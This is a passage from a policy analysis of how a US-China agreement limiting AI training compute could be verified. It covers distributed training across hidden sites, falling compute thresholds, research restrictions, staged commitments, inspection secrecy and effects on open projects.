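At declared sites, chips that the technical body can't adequately check must stay off, so the owner bears the consequences of doubt. Baker and colleagues add that the parties could, like nuclear inspectors, presume a violation when someone refuses to cooperate. Neither rule helps with a hidden site until somebody has a specific place to ask about.

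Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 as precedents for protective action. Neither country had nuclear weapons. These cases are therefore poor evidence that the United States or China could attack the other's data centres without starting a war, even though the draft agreement asks parties not to regard measured protective actions as provocative.

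### Why the limits go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the FLOP needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of g each year, the time they take to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln g years

Scher and colleagues assume that g is 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at about 6, which they describe as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

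| Fall in the FLOP needed | At 3-fold a year | At 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ | 18 months | 11 months |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

One unregistered cluster can perform between 2 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. At the higher rate, a year-long run starting within 5 to 11 months could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

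Hidden networks would also need fewer sites. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP and 34 hidden sites to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now, which a handful of sites could supply. If the hypothetical network had four nodes instead of 34, only about one in 280 of the first alerts would be genuine.

Leading models may already be closer to the limits than outsiders thought. Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. backslashN reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer could match a 2026 model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with only 10²⁴ by the middle of 2029, which would be within the limit in MIRI's proposed ban.

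That forecast assumes the people running a hidden project know the best methods, which companies try to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Secrecy could delay such a project somewhat, though former employees would know many of the methods. Some improvements may also work only in large runs.

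The rate of progress can also change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most rules for advanced AI assume that progress comes from larger and larger pretraining runs. Companies can also improve a model's answers by using more compute on each question. A limit on training FLOP does not cover this compute, although MIRI's definition does include reinforcement learning.

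### Lowering the limits

The simplest response is to lower the limits as methods improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so either the United States or China could veto it. A developer could wait a month to see whether the lower limits lasted.

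The council would also hold a review conference every three years. That is more frequent than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly conferences, but sixfold annual progress compounds to a factor of 216 over three years. To cover the same models by then, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 5 × 10²¹, below the draft's present reporting limit.

Scher and colleagues see an advantage in requiring consensus, because it makes the limits hard to relax. But it makes them equally hard to tighten, and a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. The drafters could have the limit fall automatically each year unless the council agreed to keep it. Any member could then ensure the reduction by vetoing a proposal to keep the limit. The fixed rate of reduction could still be wrong. If the limit fell threefold a year while methods improved sixfold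 a year, it would be four times too high after two years.

Lower limits also affect many more people. To keep pace with sixfold progress, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to less than half of one within two years. Scher and colleagues recognise that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and think it would be wrong to monitor them even if governments could. Monitoring them would also produce more false alarms. If the hidden nodes in the example resembled a million lawful machines instead of 100,000, only 0.3 per cent of the first alerts would be genuine.

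The technical body could exempt safe projects, such as medical software and self-driving cars. It would then have to process far more applications as the limits fell, and developers could use any exemption to hide a forbidden training run.

### Restricting research

To slow the progress that makes lower limits necessary, MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. This specifically includes distributed training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored sites. The technical body would decide which work governments must monitor and which they must ban, and parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Declared runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

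Even an imperfect restriction could help a lot. If it slowed efficiency gains from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, the compute needed to train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models would take about 11 years to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 2.6. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, which no schedule for lowering the limits could account for in advance. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

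There is some precedent for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private company. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to rule out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But AI knowledge is already much more widely spread than nuclear secrets were in 1946. The DiLoCo papers are public, so a ban could slow new versions but would not stop people from using the existing method.

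Governments would check compliance mostly by watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They suggest holding interviews, checking where researchers work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without being noticed.

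The restrictions would also stop useful work. The research that lets a hidden network survive the loss of a site also lets an honest company keep training when its hardware fails. Officials would have to decide which papers are too dangerous to publish, and some governments would surely use that power for other purposes. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and accept them only because they think limits on computing would otherwise fail.

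Monitoring human researchers may become less effective as AI does more of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. That assumption now looks doubtful. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Inspectors would then have to check whether anyone is training models at declared sites and also what the models there are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

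### Testing what models can do

Regular tests could show how capable models trained with a given amount of compute have become. MIRI's draft lets the technical body test models from declared runs and use the results to revise the limits. This is a sensible early warning, but it would underestimate what a violator could achieve with newer methods, because declared runs above 10²² FLOP can use only approved ones. The technical body would need its own small, secure programme to test newer methods.

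Kaplan would also have regulators test whether models can evade monitoring and track how much AI speeds up research. Companies would wait before using a new model to help build the next one. These measures all depend on access to the company. METR had a high level of access at Anthropic, but found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how to combine that evidence. A treaty body judging an unwilling company would probably find this even harder.

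### Accepting that verification buys time

The parties could instead accept that limits on computing will work only for a while. A few years could be very valuable if researchers used them to make AI safer. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. They also expect that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the agreement.

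Another approach is to let supervised projects continue and try to keep them ahead of what unmonitored chips can do. According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A would even publish new training methods, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to use them dangerously would be monitored. The supervised projects would have to make enough progress before smaller clusters caught up. backslashN fears that Anthropic's figures leave very little time for this, and publishing the methods would leave even less.

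## Building up commitments that states will accept

Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into ordinary offices before they have let them into data centres. An agreement on AI training would probably have to start with light duties and add more demanding ones later. This is a problem for controlling distributed training, because the duties that governments accept most easily reveal the least about it.

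### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not announced any agreement on computing power. At a Washington summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

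The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

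The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and another meeting between the presidents was due in December. The announced results include no limit on training, count of chips or right to inspect data centres.

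Even the incident channel would need information that American and Chinese AI companies do not currently provide, Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Chinese regulators have broad powers over technology companies, but several agencies share responsibility for them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need domestic reporting rules and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other.

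Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in the same article, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Events since then support his view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. But a serious accident could change the politics quickly, and governments would then have little time to design an agreement from scratch.

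### An order for the commitments

MIRI's draft treaty comes with a six-stage plan, which Scher and colleagues describe as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration on responsible AI, limited disclosures and research on verification. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential annual reports and announce major training runs in advance. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check chips, and in the fourth, they would put the whole agreement into force. The last two stages cover solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

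The weak point is the step from the third stage to the fourth. The parties would go from testing equipment to registering every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with no period in which they monitored only large sites. It would be more realistic to divide that step in two:

| Stage | What it could show about distributed training | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | How large open runs are and how well the methods work | Who is using the methods in secret |
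| Voluntary declarations | Which large sites work together on declared runs | Any site or run that a government leaves out |
| Joint trials of equipment | How reliably inspectors can recognise one site's part in a split run | Everything outside the trial |
| Monitoring of large sites and new chips | Whether large sites are training models, and where new chips go | Small sites with older chips, and some reinforcement learning |
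| Coverage of small sites | Links between small sites through their owners, suppliers and staff | Runs below the limits, and some state projects |

#### Exchanging information and making declarations

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value the AI talks for what they reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. This also gives China a reason to be careful about what it shares. The two governments could more comfortably compare their estimates of the largest decentralised training runs, since most of that evidence is public. The incident channel would help less, because a hidden run that causes no visible harm creates no incident to report.

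The annual reports in MIRI's plan would describe each country's most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the location and capacity of its data centres. They would leave out algorithms and model parameters. The reports could usefully also list all the sites that take part in each large run. This would expose little, because companies that link their data centres often advertise it. Inspectors would also learn what lawful distributed training normally looks like.

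The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Declarations still give inspectors something to check later. If a government has signed a list of its large sites, a large site missing from the list is evidence that the government was careless or lying.

A government can declare only the training runs it knows about. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that the binding rules apply to companies offering AI services to the public. Those rules might not cover a developer that trains a model but never releases it, so China would need to separately require developers to report training runs. The United States would need a similar federal law.

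#### Testing equipment together

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It was published by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, and its 12 authors include Chinese and Western scholars. Concrete claims are particularly important for distributed training. No device can test whether anyone in China is running a hidden network, but equipment might eventually test whether 10,000 particular chips did any training in March.

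Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The methods used against distributed training fit these headings fairly well. Inspections, audits and interviews are forms of oversight. Re-running declared work and using cryptography to show what a chip calculated are forms of proof. Interconnect limits and trusted monitoring equipment are part of a data centre's infrastructure.

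Cryptographic proof and infrastructure work best at sites that inspectors already know about. To find an undeclared site, the parties would depend mainly on oversight and intelligence work. Governments may prefer cryptographic proof because it exposes fewer secrets, but they would not detect a hidden network if they relied on it alone.

Shih and colleagues also consider how rivals could develop verification equipment that both trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify verification research as a suitable area for joint work. In a useful trial, one country would train a model across several declared sites with a low-communication method, while other sites served customers or generated attempts for reinforcement learning. Inspectors from the other country would then try to identify what each site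 was doing.

Most published tests have used a few chips or simulated data, so a trial with even a thousand chips would teach both countries a lot. It would also give them a realistic estimate of the false alarm rate before either had to act on an alarm. The drawback is that both would learn what the equipment fails to detect, so they would probably want to keep some of their own monitoring methods secret.

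#### Monitoring large sites, then small ones

Monitoring would start at large data centres because inspectors can find them without much help and few companies own them. The parties should begin tracking new chips from the factory at the same time or earlier. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps tripling every year, a two-year delay would leave nine times as many chips that nobody had tracked from the factory.

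Small sites would come last, since covering them requires the most intrusive measures, such as short-notice inspections and rules that count one owner's chips across many addresses. The parties could begin with owners who hold a few hundred chips in several places, and add single servers in hospitals and universities after gaining more experience.

### Secrets and sovereignty

Governments will probably object most strongly that inspections expose secrets. A company's model parameters may be its most valuable property, and the same data centre might also do work for an army or an intelligence agency. MIRI's draft creates an additional problem because it permits states to bomb data centres as a last resort, so a government that discloses its sites also shows its rival where to strike.

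An article on the legal site Lawfare describes technical methods that let one party run agreed software on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that it used the right software and data. Amodo, which builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the matter, favours checking narrow claims, such as whether the model in use has passed certain tests (*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*).

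These methods could protect a great deal at declared sites. But cryptography can't show that a party has connected the monitoring equipment to all its chips, so somebody would still have to inspect the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, treats the tension between transparency and security as a basic difficulty for any such agreement. One scheme it considers workable combines special-purpose equipment in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run private calculations.

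The order of the stages also reduces the objection. Rivals can already see most very large sites from space, so a government gives away little by declaring them. It would give away more by declaring small sites, which come later. Military sites are harder because the armed forces would oppose including them, but exempting them would let a state do its forbidden training on a base. The parties might accept checks that cover only the number of chips at a military site and the speed of its outside connections. These checks would limit the site's part in a conventional distributed run, but they wouldn't stop a state from training a model at that site alone.

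Some governments will object to foreign inspection in principle, however little it reveals. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China's public statements are more favorable to international governance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi calling for a global governance framework and measures to prevent a loss of control. However, MIRI wants a treaty and chose the quotations to show China's willingness, and supporting a framework is a much smaller commitment than accepting American inspectors.

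China already lets the IAEA inspect civil nuclear sites alongside two Chinese agencies, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*. An AI agreement could copy this by having domestic officials accompany foreign inspectors. That would make inspections easier to accept at commercial data centres, but the nuclear precedent is much weaker for military sites or surprise visits to undeclared buildings.

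### Small users and the concentration of power

An agreement on distributed training must eventually cover people who own only a few servers. They would have to fill in forms, ask permission to move equipment and perhaps admit inspectors. Critics can fairly say that governments would be watching thousands of harmless users to catch a handful of violators.

A higher limit on training would exempt many of these users from registration. If the ban began at 10²⁶ FLOP, the registration threshold could be 100 H100-equivalents instead of 16, and a violator would still need to run about 32 sites for a year, even if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency. But better training methods would pressure the parties to lower both numbers, so the higher limits would work for only a few years.

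The agreement could also concentrate power. MIRI's draft would give two governments a veto over the rules, and its technical body would decide which large training runs could go ahead. Well-connected companies might get approvals that newcomers could not. A repressive government could use its chip registry to take computing power away from its critics and cite the treaty as justification.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian control, but they think the risk is smaller than on the present course. They have a point, since five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. However, although few can afford to train a leading model today, a newcomer can still raise the money. The agreement would legally bar newcomers from trying, and they could do little if the United States or China refused to let them.

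*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, would rule out measures that create a regulator likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Several of MIRI's provisions would be hard to reconcile with that standard. The early stages would fit it better, because information exchanges and equipment trials don't require anyone to license research. For the later stages, the drafters could require written reasons for each refusal, allow appeals to a body that neither country controls, and forbid using registry data for other purposes.

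### Countries outside the agreement

A country that limits its own training may let another overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

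Companies also rent computing power in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The American restrictions announced in November may reduce both shares. But an agreement that counted only chips on Chinese and American soil could miss a large part of what Chinese companies use. An agreement should count rented chips towards the customer's total and require the countries that host the data centres to report them.

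MIRI proposes offering other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and applying sanctions and ultimately force to those that still refuse to join. The two leading powers could probably persuade most countries to join, since they control much of the chip supply. The remaining holdouts are a bigger problem when training is distributed, because a developer could split a run across several countries that don't inspect small sites. The parties should therefore sell AI chips to a country outside the agreement only if it keeps a registry and gives inspectors access. MIRI's draft would normally ban such sales altogether, but a ban would give those countries more reason to buy from smugglers or build their own chip factories.

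States might also leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The United States and China seem unlikely to do this. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's registered clusters, but these would make both countries more reluctant to join. A staged agreement requires less trust at the start. If a party left during the first three stages, the others would mostly lose information, and they would have some warning before giving up much of their own training.

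### What open projects would lose

Clark argues that decentralised training could let universities, small countries and volunteer groups build models that none of them could afford alone. People who distrust a few large companies have good reason to want this. An agreement aimed at hidden networks could easily destroy such open projects, because both may use the same software and similar hardware.

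The open projects so far are small enough that most proposed limits would not restrict them. The largest, Covenant-72B, would have to grow about 20-fold to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 200-fold to reach 10²⁶. If the organiser registered each run and published its size, contributors with one or two graphics cards would not have to do anything.

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves much less room, since Covenant-72B already used nearly half of that. The draft's restrictions on research create a conflict with no neat solution, because a method that helps volunteers train across a thousand sites will also help a hidden network. Restricting the research may be justified if small networks come close to training dangerous models, but at present it would definitely hinder open projects and bring limited benefit.

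### Starting with large sites or waiting for full coverage

There is a good case for waiting until an agreement can also cover small sites. A partial agreement restrains those who comply and encourages the rest to move to sites that nobody inspects. A government that kept to the rules could then fall behind a rival that used those sites. A partial agreement might also make the public feel safe and remove the pressure for anything stronger, as happened when the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions.

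But the harm from waiting grows quickly. If training methods keep improving sixfold a year, then in three years a single unregistered cluster, running for about a year, could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Negotiators who waited three years for a way to cover small sites might have to cover far smaller sites than they had planned for.

If Rahman's simulations are right, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP on very small sites would for now cost billions of dollars. But under a partial agreement, a violator could spend less by using a few sites just below the size that inspectors monitor. States therefore have to set each limit in a partial agreement with the others in mind.

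Suppose inspectors monitor only sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. One site just below that size could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run within a year, so a ban on runs of that size would be easy to evade. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would be harder to evade, because a violator would need roughly three to eight such sites for a year, depending on the number format and utilisation. But it would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and it would do little to restrain developers who progress through better methods.

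If the parties monitored sites down to 1,000 H100-equivalents, they would have about the same margin with a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellites probably can't find sites that small, so inspectors would depend on sales records and owners' declarations. These thresholds are a reasonable aim for the first binding agreement. They would cover far fewer sites than MIRI's draft, and the parties could start with sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents and gradually add smaller ones.

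The agreement should also be designed to be easy to extend. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. For distributed training, the agreement would give inspectors a right of access to small sites from the start, but suspend it until an agreed event occurred. That event might be a public decentralised run above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a chip count that showed enough chips missing for a forbidden run.

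These events are easier to define in advance than a dangerous level of ability, and neither country could prevent the first one by hiding its own records. The access should then begin automatically unless both countries vote to delay it, because otherwise either could veto the extension. If they refuse such a trigger, an agreement covering only large sites is probably still better than waiting, but its drafters should expect it to stay partial for a long time.
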